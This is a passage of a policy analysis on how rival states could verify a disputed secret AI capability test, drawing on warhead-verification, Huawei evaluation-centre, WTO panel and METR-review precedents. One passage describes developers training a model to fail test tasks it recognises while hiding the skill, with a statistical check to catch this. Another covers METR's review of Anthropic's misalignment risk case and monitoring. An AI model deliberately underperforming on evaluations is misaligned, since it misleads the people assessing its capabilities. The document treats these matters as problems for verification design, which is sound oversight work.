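Sometimes inspectors have to check an object that is itself secret. A nuclear-armed state might agree to dismantle a warhead and invite inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons to confirm that it has done so. The inspectors need to know that the container holds a warhead and not scrap metal, but a close look could teach them how to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-armed states from helping other states build nuclear weapons, and bars those states from seeking such help.

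Britain and Norway practised managed access together. In their first exercises Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host "Torland", and Britain, which has them, played the non-nuclear inspector "Luvania". In December 2008 the inspectors visited the mock facilities in Norway and negotiated what they would be allowed to do. They returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantling of a single notional warhead. Britain played the host in a further exercise in 2010. According to a UK government paper (2012), Luvania had to gain confidence in Torland's declaration about the warhead and follow the item through dismantlement, while Torland had to prove its compliance without giving away secrets.

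Their main tool was an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation coming from a sealed container. A computer inside the device checks the measurement against criteria that the two sides have agreed. It shows the inspectors only a yes or a no, because the full measurement could reveal details of the secret object's design. According to the Norwegian research institute NORSAR (2012), inspectors would use the device alongside other techniques to verify whether a container holds an item covered by the treaty, and to keep track of it during dismantlement.

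The host may worry that such a device secretly records the measurement, and the inspectors may worry that it gives a positive result whatever it measures. Britain and Norway therefore designed it together. According to the UK government (2010), the technology was first field-tested during the June 2009 visit, using two jointly designed prototypes. The exercises showed that the two teams could carry out such a procedure, but they could not show whether it would work between hostile states, since Britain and Norway are allies and neither stood to lose anything from a bad result.

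### When the inspector has secrets too

In all these cases, the host knew roughly how the inspectors worked. Iran knew where the wipes would be taken, and the British and Norwegian teams had built their device together. The IAEA withheld some of its evidence from Iran, as the dispute over documents showed, but not its sampling method. In a dispute over a held-out AI test, much of the method is secret. If B's model is unreleased, B will also want to keep the weights secret from A.

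When B contests the verdict, the two states also swap roles, so B now wants to inspect and A has something to protect. A version of Article 7 for this situation would let A withhold material for a few listed reasons, as long as B could still find out whether the verdict was sound. But Article 7 works because the IAEA, which is not one of the rivals, decides what the inspectors need. B would probably ask for all 200 test items and A would probably say that B needed none, so someone outside the dispute would have to decide. Even an international inspectorate could not make that decision if it had run the test, because it would be judging its own work.

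Covering secret items also works less well in AI tests, because those items are the evidence. A pesticide manufacturer can put a sheet over its control panel while inspectors test the contents of a tank, since the panel has nothing to do with chemical weapons. If A blacks out the task in a prompt and shows B only the general instructions, an expert cannot tell whether the task is broken. The warhead exercises are a closer precedent, because the secret object was also the thing to be verified.

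An information barrier for AI would run the secret test on the secret model and show only whether the score was above the limit. That would protect both sides' secrets, but if the test were faulty, the barrier would reproduce the faulty verdict. Yes-or-no answers are more useful for narrow questions. A program could show B whether the tested file matches its own release, whether any run exceeded the permitted number of attempts, or whether the answer to a task appears in the task's own folder, but it could not reliably determine whether a test question was fair.

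B could also misuse the answers. If it may submit altered models, it can remove one skill at a time, see when the verdict changes, and so learn what the secret items test. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities. The agreement would therefore have to limit how many models B may submit and fix the questions in advance.

Random selection works better for AI tests than for buildings. If one building out of 40 hides a forbidden laboratory, inspectors who enter ten at random have only a one in four chance of finding it. B has to show that many test items are faulty, and if many are, a small random sample will probably include at least one. Chemical inspectors can also use their judgement in choosing buildings. B's expert could similarly use the pass and fail records to request items that weak models passed and strong models failed. These items should be added to the random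 draw rather than replace it, because B can generalise to the unread items only from a random sample.

The duty to offer alternatives is probably the most valuable rule to keep. If A refuses to show a test item because it describes an unpatched flaw, A could offer a harmless item of the same kind and similar difficulty. The substitute could help B check the grading, but it could not prove that the original item was sound. A stricter rule would count every pass on a withheld item as a failure.

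In the constructed example with 200 items and a limit of 50 per cent, B's model passed 124. Suppose A withholds 20 of those passes. The model still has 104, or 52 per cent, and the verdict stands. But now only 4 invalid passes among the 104 would bring the score down to the limit. If exactly 4 are invalid, an expert who reads 20 of the 104 at random will find at least one with a probability of

1 − (84 × 83 × 82 × 81) / (104 × 103 × 102 × 101) ≈ 0.58.

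If A had withheld nothing, B would have needed 24 invalid passes, and the same draw would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. To reach even 95 per cent now, the expert would have to read 55 items, so hiding 20 items would mean exposing 35 more. A would do better to write a test with as few dangerous items as possible.

A could add another safeguard, modelled on the IAEA's numbered samples. It could mix the transcripts of B's model with those of other models, remove the names and send them to graders in several countries. This would make it harder for the graders to favour or punish B, although they might still recognise a model by its style. They would also have to see the tasks, so A would need to trust them to keep the tasks secret.

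Parchin also shows why the evidence has to be secured early. Iran had years to alter the building, but A could alter a test file in seconds without leaving a physical trace such as a uranium particle. A cryptographic commitment that A had published before the dispute would expose such a change.

None of these tools protects A from the harm of showing a test item to B. A centrifuge plant works just as well after inspectors have seen more than its owner wanted, but a test item may be useless once B's developers know what is in it. If each dispute exposes 20 of the 200 items and A has to retire them, ten disputes will use up as many items as the whole test contains. A can avoid that loss only if the person who reads the items for B keeps them from B's developers.

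## Security-cleared nationals of the accused state

One of B's own citizens is the obvious choice to send. B's engineers would accept that person's judgement more readily than a foreigner's, and someone who knows how B trains its models will notice mistakes that a stranger would miss. No AI agreement provides for cleared experts, so the procedure below is hypothetical.

### From nomination to report

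B has to choose the candidates, because it will not believe people whom A has picked. It should name them when the agreement takes effect, since vetting takes months and a dispute may leave only days. Suppose B lists twelve people. A may strike up to eight without giving reasons, because a reason could reveal what its intelligence service knows about a candidate. When a dispute begins, B picks two of those remaining. If A could strike all twelve, B might have no expert. MIRI's draft treaty carries this risk for its inspectors, because both sides must approve them.

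Because the number of names that can be struck from the list is capped, B could fill it with intelligence officers. The agreement could exclude anyone who works for B's security services or for the developer of the accused model. But many people who can judge whether a hacking task is fair probably work for one or the other.

A then vets the candidates. Vetting normally means investigating a person's finances, contacts and past, but A can do little of this for a citizen of B, because the records, neighbours and former employers are in a rival country. A can still read the candidate's publications and check its own intelligence files. Its approval would therefore mean only that it has found nothing against the person.

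The two experts would see a random sample of the tasks that B's model passed, with the answer keys, grading rules and transcripts. A should also let them run the grading program on their own answers, such as an empty file, to see whether it accepts nonsense. They don't need to know how A obtained the model or which agency suggested a task.

The experts would work in a room that A controls, on A's computers, without phones or a network connection. B will worry that A altered the files before the visit. A's earlier cryptographic commitment removes that worry if the experts can recompute the codes with a program that both states have inspected.

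The experts may take notes in a numbered notebook that stays in the room. A should not read it, because the notes show what B suspects. The experts therefore seal it every evening, and both sides watch it being destroyed at the end. These rules protect long material such as answer keys and program code, but not anything short enough to remember, such as the fact that a task involves a flaw in the login of a particular pump controller.

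At the end, the experts fill in a report form that the two states agreed in advance. It gives the number of tasks they read, the number of passes they consider invalid, the type of fault in each, and anything A refused to show them. In the example with 200 tasks and a limit of 50 per cent, they might report reading 20 of the 124 passes and finding 3 invalid, two because the answer was in the task's folder and one because the grading program accepted an empty file. Such a report reveals almost nothing about the tasks. At the same rate, about 19 of the 124 passes would be invalid. B needs 24 to get down to the limit, and a sample of 20 is too small to rule that number out, so B could demand a second draw.

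A reviews the report for secrets before it leaves the room, and may delete details but not numbers or conclusions. Someone outside the dispute should settle any disagreement over deletions within days, because A could otherwise hold the report back until sanctions have begun. Officially, the experts may tell their government only what is in the report.

### When the expert goes home

A clearance works because the state that grants it can punish a leak, so a clearance from A cannot bind B's experts once they return home. A can imprison its own officials for passing on a secret, but it cannot arrest B's experts in B, and B is unlikely to extradite its own citizens for helping it. Even an honest expert may be unable to stay silent, because B's security service can ask for everything the expert remembers and B's law can make it a crime to refuse.

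The accusing state will prefer candidates with weak ties to the accused state's government, such as a professor with a post abroad or an engineer who emigrated years ago. People in the accused state will trust those candidates least. If the professor confirms the verdict, the accused state can say that the accuser bribed or threatened the witness. An officer from the accused state's cyber command would be more credible at home, but would probably report everything to the command.

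Four measures could partly replace the missing threat of punishment.

| Measure | What it achieves | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews the written report | Keeps secrets out of the official account | The experts can still talk in private |
| The experts may not work for AI developers for some years | Stops them from using what they saw in a later job | B has to enforce the ban, and one conversation is enough to pass on a task |
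| The experts read only tasks that A is about to retire | Makes the exact tasks nearly worthless to B | Dangerous knowledge stays dangerous, and old tasks hint at what new ones will be like |
| Each state lets the other's experts read its secret tests | Gives B something to lose | Both states need tests worth protecting, and A has to notice the leak |

Experts covered by an employment ban would need compensation, because they could earn a great deal at an AI company. The two states could pay it from a common fund. They could also publish the experts' names, so that A would notice if one of them joined a developer. The ban could end when A has retired every task the expert saw. These measures still rely on B to discipline experts whose violations benefited it.

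Retiring tasks is a stronger protection because it does not depend on anyone's honesty. Suppose A replaces a quarter of its 200 tasks after each round of testing. A first commits to the tasks, and the two states then randomly draw the 50 to be retired. These would include about 31 of the 124 passes. The experts could read all 31 without seeing any task that A meant to keep, and because the draw was random, the 31 would be a fair sample of the 124. This schedule suits a state that tests in regular rounds, but it is less useful for a single test of a newly discovered model, when A may need the same tasks again within weeks.

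A could also use the tasks the experts have read to detect leaks. Suppose it gives B's next model 20 of those tasks and 20 new ones of the same kind and difficulty, and the model solves 2 of the old tasks and 12 of the new ones. If the experts' access had made no difference, the model would do this much worse on the old tasks only about once in 900 trials. A would have good evidence that someone had trained the model to fail tasks it recognised, but not of who had leaked the tasks. B's developers could avoid detection by suppressing the whole skill, but that is harder to do without weakening the model.

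Without a way to detect leaks, an exchange of secrets would do little to deter them. In such an exchange, each state's experts would read the other state's secret tests of their models, and each state would know that if it leaked those tests, the other could leak its tests in return. This might suit the United States and China, since each could test the other's models. It would not work with a small state that has no test of its own, or with an international inspectorate, which could hardly leak a member's secrets in retaliation. A mistaken suspicion of a leak could also lead the two states to ruin each other's tests.

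### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The main precedent comes from Britain, whose telephone companies used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for weaknesses in that equipment. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, who held British security clearances and examined Huawei's source code, the human-readable text of its programs.

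The roles are reversed in the dispute between A and B. The Banbury staff held the testing state's clearance and examined the secrets of the company under suspicion, whereas B's experts would come from the accused state and read the testing state's secrets. The Banbury staff were also subject to British courts. The centre's record therefore doesn't show whether a citizen of B would keep A's secrets after returning home, but it does provide tested rules for people who answer to two sides.

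In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that staff paid by Huawei could be independent, and recommended that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, employ them instead. Kim Darroch, then the National Security Adviser, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that the centre's staff needed complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers, and that Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would hinder outsiders. GCHQ could already veto appointments through vetting, and Darroch recommended that it also lead the selection of senior staff and chair a new oversight board, with Huawei as deputy chair. An AI agreement could divide control similarly, with B paying the experts and A vetting them.

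According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), all 39 of the centre's staff at the end of 2020 needed Developed Vetting, the level that Britain requires for its intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, sponsored the clearances. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. One person had waited more than twelve, partly because of the pandemic. If Britain needs six months to vet someone to work at a centre on its own soil, A could not vet a citizen of B in the middle of a dispute.

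The staff could do their core work only inside the secure building. When the pandemic restricted access to it, product evaluations fell from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020.

The centre's staff found many flaws in Huawei's equipment. The Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated", but its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) offered only "limited assurance" and described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. In 2019 the staff had discovered critical flaws in equipment that handles users' connections. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major fault, and the NCSC made the company rewrite the code. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that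 the centre reported, but the board saw no overall improvement in quality.

The staff also had to check that the code they read matched the code in Britain's networks. By the end of 2019, nine years after the centre opened, they had confirmed this for eight versions of Huawei's products. B's experts would have an easier task, because a fingerprint of the model's file takes little time to compute.

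From 2012 the centre sent its findings to Huawei's headquarters at the same time as the NCSC and the affected telephone companies, so Huawei did not have to wait for its accuser to decide what to share. In rare cases the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while British operators protected their networks, as it did in 2019. A could adopt both rules by giving B the experts' conclusions at once and holding back any dangerous detail until the flaw is fixed.

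The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, using auditors with the same clearance as the staff. The board's chair and its deputy chair from Huawei had to agree on the auditor. The auditors examined budgets, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products to evaluate, the reports and Huawei's cooperation. For 2020 they found, among other things, that six of nine hardware deliveries from Huawei had arrived late and that a letter from Huawei giving the centre's director authority over money and staff had lapsed in December. The board was satisfied that neither problem had compromised the centre.

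But the auditors checked only whether the staff were independent of Huawei, not whether they were independent of GCHQ, which vetted them, led the senior appointments and chaired the board. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a blog post by an outsider, raised the possibility that the centre's real purpose was to find flaws GCHQ could use for spying, because Huawei's code hardly seemed secret enough to justify such a high clearance. The post offered no evidence, but many people in B would suspect any expert A had cleared in this way. An audit of B's experts would have to cover pressure from both governments.

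Britain learned a lot about Huawei. In an answer republished by the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament, the government said it knew more about the company and its risks than any other country. A would have reason to fear the reverse, because over several disputes B's experts could learn how A designs its tests, even if they never passed on a single task.

The board's reports carried unusual weight because Huawei executives sat on it. Members tried to reach consensus, although GCHQ had the final say, and they agreed the 2020 and 2021 reports unanimously, so Huawei's own executives endorsed a finding of serious defects in its products. The reports had no confidential annex, so outsiders could read the full assessment. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), by the American law firm Skadden, judged that the board's March 2019 report supported US officials' concerns with significant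 technical detail. Huawei did not reject the procedure. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* said that its collaboration with the British government "continues to work properly". But Huawei wanted to keep selling in Britain, and a state facing sanctions might be less patient.

The board's confidentiality rule barred anyone who received information through the board from disclosing it without the owner's consent, except in response to a court order or "other legal requirement". If an AI agreement copied that exception, B could release its experts from their promise by passing a law requiring them to disclose the information.

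The centre's findings did not decide Huawei's future in Britain. According to the NCSC, Huawei responded to American sanctions in 2019 by replacing American components with its own designs. When the United States tightened the sanctions in 2020, the NCSC doubted that it and the centre could still vouch for some of the new products, and the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024) quotes a minister giving the remaining deadlines as the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

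The public reports stopped after June 2021. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited the Telegraph's account that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had shelved the next one. In June 2024 TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the board's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. The company that holds the centre still exists, and CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists a routine filing from December 2025, but this does not show that anyone in Banbury still tests equipment. An AI agreement should require publication, because the board's rules left the distribution of its reports to the National Security Adviser's discretion and the government could therefore stop publishing them without breaking any promise.

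### Approved persons in the aircraft disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a closer match for the roles, because its disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing let each side's people see the other side's secrets. Named representatives and outside advisers, called approved persons, could read the most sensitive business data in a locked room. Anyone without approval had to leave the hearing when a speaker was about to mention such data, according to the WTO's *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*. The WTO's *Conditional Tax Incentives for Large Civil Aircraft* reserves this level of protection for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptional harm". Its rule for ordinary confidential information would suit an AI agreement well. If the panel of judges rejects a party's claim of confidentiality, that party must either lift the label or withdraw the information.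 In May 2013 the European Union accused the United States of breaking the confidentiality rules and gaining unauthorised access to its data, and the panel ruled on both complaints within about two weeks. Other governments saw much less, because the public version of a Boeing ruling in the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2019* omits the secret data and marks the gaps. The comparison is limited because a leaked price may lose a company a sale but does not help anyone hide a dangerous AI model.

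### Whom a cleared expert can convince

A cleared expert from B is probably the best person to find technical errors, because B's engineers know how their model tends to behave. They may know, for example, that it sometimes prints a program's expected result without running it, and that a poorly written grading program counts this as a success. An outsider could read the same transcript and miss this. If the verdict turns out to be sound and B has to change the model, the expert can also explain the fault to B's developers in terms they accept.

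B's government would gain a reliable private answer if it trusted the person it sent. It could then drop a hopeless challenge before it became a public dispute. A would gain less, because it would have to show tasks to someone it could not punish.

Third parties would learn little from an expert who may not speak publicly. A could announce that B's expert had found nothing serious, and B could announce that the expert had found fatal errors but A had censored the report. Other states would have no way to tell which account was true.

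If the expert may speak, the value of the testimony depends on what it says. Suppose a third party considers the verdict as likely to be wrong as right. It expects an expert from B to report serious faults 90 per cent of the time if the verdict is wrong, but also 60 per cent of the time if it is sound, out of loyalty or fear. If the expert reports serious faults, the probability that the verdict is wrong rises only from 50 to 60 per cent:

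0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

If the expert instead confirms the verdict, the probability that it is sound rises to 80 per cent:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

The figures are invented, but the imbalance would remain for any expert whom others expect to favour B. A has more to gain from a public statement than it may think, and B has a reason to prevent one. The two states should therefore agree before any dispute to publish the report whatever its conclusion, and to let the experts answer questions about it. Even then, some experts would not risk confirming the verdict, because they would have to live in B afterwards.

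The experts can make a finding of faults more convincing by listing the faulty tasks by number. If they report that the folder for task 47 contained the answer, someone both states trust can open the folder and check.

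## Multinational expert panels with full access

A neutral panel of experts from other countries would avoid the main weakness of using a cleared expert, who has to return to the accused state afterwards. State A would have less reason to fear that its tasks would reach B's developers, and other governments would have less reason to suspect the reviewers of covering for B. No AI agreement provides for such a panel, so the seven-member panel below is a hypothetical example based on proposals and on rules in other treaties.

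### Choosing the members

States have usually preferred to do their own inspecting. At a workshop in April 2026, research teams used an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two parties inspected each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* In multilateral treaties, 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms relied on an international institution, and members did the rest of the inspecting themselves. According to Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues in *Who Watches?*, 26 per cent used bodies created by the treaty and 21 per cent used existing outside bodies. Under a treaty between only the United States and China, the two would probably inspect each other, and a panel would suit an agreement with many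 members better.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. States seem to agree when they expect a dispute, since Chennery and colleagues found that institutions handle 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violator. But that count covers only what states signed, and states often leave such powers unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that nobody demands a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect, and they want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. An AI agreement could likewise convene a panel automatically after every finding of a breach, so that B would not have to request one and A could not refuse it.

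A panel also needs a way to choose its members. MIRI's draft treaty requires both sides to approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection. Because the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours, the treaty's inspectorate keeps lists of approved officials. Joint approval means both sides have accepted the team, but the article has no rule for resolving a deadlock. A veto over appointments can stop a body from working. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, lost the ability to take new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

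The WTO has a better rule for the panels that first hear trade disputes. If the two sides cannot agree on the panelists within 20 days, either may ask the director-general to appoint them. An AI agreement could combine such a deadline with a lottery. For example, its member states could keep a list of 40 experts. After a verdict, A and B could each strike ten names without giving reasons, and a public draw would pick seven of the remaining 20.

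Some biased experts would slip through. Suppose that 5 of the remaining 20 would side with A whatever the evidence, and that B failed to spot them. The chance that the draw gives them a majority of at least four is

(5 × 455 + 1 × 105) / 77,520 ≈ 0.03.

The chance that at least one of them gets a seat is much higher, at 92 per cent. If the panel had to be unanimous, that one member could block any finding in B's favour. A majority rule is therefore much safer, and the lottery protects B better than a long argument over each candidate.

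The WTO bars citizens of the disputing countries from its panels unless the parties agree otherwise, but the International Court of Justice lets a state with no judge of its own nationality on the bench appoint one for the case. B would benefit from a panel member of its own who could vouch for the procedure at home, as Huawei's executives did on the Banbury board. But that member would return to B after having full access to A's test, which is the same problem a cleared expert poses. A would probably find it easier to accept a seven-member panel that excludes both nationalities and leaves B's technical objections to a separate cleared expert.

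Citizenship is also a crude test of loyalty. A Swiss engineer may hold shares in an American AI company, and a Brazilian professor may depend on free computing time from a Chinese one. An expert's government may be a military ally of A or heavily in debt to B. Before the strikes begin, candidates should at least disclose to both A and B their employers, grants, shares and government work for the past five years. If A alone picked the foreign experts, as South Korea did when it investigated the 2010 sinking of its warship Cheonan, B could dismiss the panel as A's friends.

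### Experts who helped make the original assessment

A WTO dispute over hormones in beef produced a rule that an AI agreement should copy. The European Communities (EC), the European Union's name at the WTO at the time, had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The WTO ruled against the ban in 1998, and the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs. The EC later produced new risk assessments and changed its law. In November 2004 it complained that the United States should have lifted the tariffs, according to USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*.

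Two of the scientists consulted by the panel that heard the case, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had helped evaluate the same hormones for JECFA, a joint committee of two United Nations agencies. JECFA had reached more reassuring conclusions than the EC, so the panel was in effect asking the two men whether the EC had been right to disagree with their committee's findings. The US government maintained that the choice of experts did not violate the EC's due process rights (USTR). In October 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that it did, because both men had been directly involved in the JECFA evaluations.

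Nobody had to prove that either scientist was biased. *Independence of Experts and Standards for Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (2017) interprets the WTO's rules of conduct the same way, to mean that an expert's institutional affiliation alone can cast doubt on their impartiality.

In an AI dispute, the rule would exclude everyone who wrote A's tasks, ran them or graded the answers, as well as the staff of any partner institute. CAISI and its British counterpart assessed Kimi K3 together, so British testers could not sit on a panel reviewing a verdict from such a joint assessment, even if Britain were not a party to the dispute. A's testers should not vote, but they should still appear before the panel to explain what they did, since nobody else can say why they allowed fifty attempts at a task instead of five.

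The hormones case also shows why such objections should be settled early. The EC won its point about the experts almost four years after filing the complaint. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's main findings but could not decide for itself whether the EC now complied, and both countries kept their sanctions on EC exports (WTO, 2008). Sanctions based on a flawed panel's findings could outlast the usefulness of the AI model in dispute. An AI agreement should therefore require an outsider to rule on conflicts of interest within days, before panel members see any evidence.

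### The question the panel has to answer

A panel could ask whether A's verdict is right, or only whether it is reasonable, and the choice can decide the case. In the example with 200 tasks and a limit of 50 per cent, a model from B passed 124. Suppose that in 30 of those passes the model crashed the target system while breaking into it. A's graders counted these as successes, but stricter graders would not have. Under the strict rule the model has 94 passes, or 47 per cent, and there is no breach.

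A wins if the panel asks whether the verdict is reasonable, because competent people could grade the tasks either way. But to judge whether the verdict is right, the panel has to decide for itself what counts as a success, and B may well win.

The Appellate Body chose the more modest question in the hormones case, holding that a panel should decide only whether coherent reasoning and respectable science support a government's risk assessment, not whether the assessment is correct. *Administrative Law Tools and the “Mood” of the Appellate Body decision* (2008) commends the ruling for its careful treatment of this issue and of the burden of proof. The panel can also answer the modest question faster, and its seven outsiders do not have to claim that they understand the test better than the people who built it.

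But the deference in the hormones case protected a government's right to decide what its own population eats. A's verdict affects another country, and a state that uses its assessment to justify sanctions, or even a strike on a data centre, has a much weaker claim to deference. B would also object that A wrote the test and should not benefit from its own vague grading rules.

The agreement could have the panel decide questions of fact for itself, such as whether the answer was in a task's folder or whether A exceeded the permitted number of attempts. On questions of judgement, such as how to grade a crash, the panel would accept any reasonable choice that A had fixed in writing before the test. If A had fixed nothing, the panel would apply the reading more favourable to B, which would give A a strong reason to write down its rules in advance.

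Even with full access, some cases will remain unclear. A may have lost the transcripts of forty runs, or B may have deleted the version that A tested. A panel that may only answer yes or no would have to guess, so it needs the option of answering that it cannot tell. The agreement must specify who loses in that case. The simplest rule is that the side responsible for the missing evidence loses. Otherwise A loses, because it made the accusation.

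### Access to the model and the test

Full access means A gives the panel the tasks, answer keys and grading program, along with the transcripts and logs of every run. The panel also needs to be able to use the model. If the transcripts show the model solving a task suspiciously fast, the members can only find out why by giving it the same task with the answer file removed.

B may be reluctant to hand over an unreleased model, and A may have a copy obtained through spying. Each state can give the panel a fingerprint of its own file, and the panel can tell both states whether the fingerprints match without revealing either one. If they differ, B may have supplied the fingerprint of another model, so the panel would have to compare the models' weights. A model trained from another usually still resembles it strongly.

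A panel can do more than a cleared expert because A does not have to ration the tasks. Suppose checking one pass takes two hours and two members check each of the 124 passes. The work would take 496 hours in total, or about nine working days for each of the seven members. The panel would then have a count of the invalid passes instead of an estimate from a sample of 20.

The panel would then hold both A's test and B's model, and intelligence services would want to break in. Attackers already target reviewers. In March 2026 someone stole an access key from METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and used up a large amount of its credit. In May attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. A panel holding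 two governments' secrets would face much stronger attackers, which is an argument for keeping all the material at one closed site and none on the members' own computers.

### One-bit reports

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have proposed the most restricted kind of reviewer. Human assessors would work in a data centre on neutral ground that both states monitor. Automated programs would do most of the checking, and the assessors would step in when a program found something odd or one state challenged the other. They would see only material that its owner had agreed to show them. For each judgement, they would send out a single bit, meaning yes or no. The proposal mentions signalling with flags that both sides could watch from far outside the building.

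The proposal deals with a state that has to prove its own compliance. But in a dispute over a secret test, both states have secrets to protect, so A would have to approve access to the tasks and B would have to approve access to the model. Either could stop the review by refusing, unless the agreement treats a refusal as a concession.

Limiting assessors to a yes-or-no answer is a good way to protect secrets because it leaves no room for other details. In a ten-page report, an assessor could reveal a detail by accident or deliberately encode one in the wording, and no censor could be sure of catching it.

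The weak point is the assessor's memory, which, as the researchers note, can't be wiped like a computer when the work is over. They therefore suggest controls on the assessors' later lives. A moderate version would bar assessors from working for any government or major AI company for some years. An extreme version would have them live and work for years in places cut off from outside networks. The researchers consider the extreme version unworkable in most cases and would reserve it for disputes that could otherwise end the agreement. They suggest giving assessors the most sensitive material early in their term and harmless work afterwards, so that they have something useful to do while they wait.

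If each of seven engineers could earn $500,000 a year in industry, compensating them all for a five-year employment ban would cost $17.5 million, which two states arguing over sanctions could easily pay. Years in isolation would be harder to compensate for, and the people who would volunteer for them might not be the ones a panel wants.

The one-bit answer also has a serious political drawback. B would learn only that a panel of strangers disagreed with it, so it could not correct its model or tell its engineers what they had missed. Third parties could not judge whether the assessors had been careful. They would have to trust the panel completely or ignore it, and a government that already leaned towards B would ignore it. Even A could not find out which of its tasks were broken.

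Publishing the vote count would tell outsiders much more than announcing only the majority's decision. Suppose that each of seven members is right 80 per cent of the time, that they make mistakes independently, and that an outsider begins with no opinion. If the panel announces only that a majority upheld the verdict, the outsider should be about 97 per cent confident in it. If the outsider knows the vote was 4 to 3, that falls to 80 per cent, and if it was 7 to 0, it rises above 99.9 per cent. Members who read the same files and discuss them will not be fully independent, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. To help with this, they could vote once in secret before their first discussion and publish that count along with the final one.

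The number of possible messages gives a rough measure of how much a report could leak.

| What the panel publishes | Possible messages | What it tells outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a majority upheld the verdict | 2 | Which side won |
| The vote of seven members | 8 | Which side won, and how divided the panel was |
| The vote, and the number of invalid passes among 124 | 1,000 | Also how far the corrected score is from the limit |
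| A written report with deletions | Practically unlimited | The panel's reasons, as far as the secrets allow |

A message chosen from a thousand possibilities carries about ten bits, far less than a paragraph describing one task. The third row would therefore reveal almost nothing that A wants to keep secret, and it would let anyone redo the subtraction that decides the case. If the panel found 9 invalid passes, the score would fall from 62 to 57.5 per cent and the finding of breach would stand. Limiting the answer to a single bit makes sense for questions that the two states might ask repeatedly with slightly altered models, but a panel answers once, about one fixed model.

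Panel members who dissent need some protection, because those who vote against a powerful state may face pressure from its embassy or from an employer that does business there. The WTO publishes dissenting opinions in its panel reports without naming their authors. An AI panel could do the same, and B would learn from those opinions which of its arguments was strongest. A would want to remove secrets from the dissents, as from any other text, but it should not be able to hide that a dissent exists.

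### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The AI industry already has reviewers who see withheld material and report on it publicly. In 2026 METR reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Like A, Anthropic had reached a conclusion and held the evidence for it. The reviews were voluntary and involved no accused state or sanctions, but they show what a reader can learn from a conclusion when part of the evidence is secret.

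The review of 20 October covered the section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only Anthropic's full internal report from August, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have deleted passages or stopped publication, but it deleted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

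METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But the reviewers attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also said that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

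Outsiders could check part of this, because the public, redacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument as eight numbered claims, and a reader can see whether the conclusion follows from them. They could not see the missing examples, but they did learn which way the secret evidence pointed, and Anthropic is unlikely to have told them that on its own. The same sentence from a neutral panel would be very valuable to B. A reviewer who upholds a finding but criticises the work behind it is also more believable than one who only approves.

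METR investigated much more deeply in a second project, but the public saw less of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. But METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

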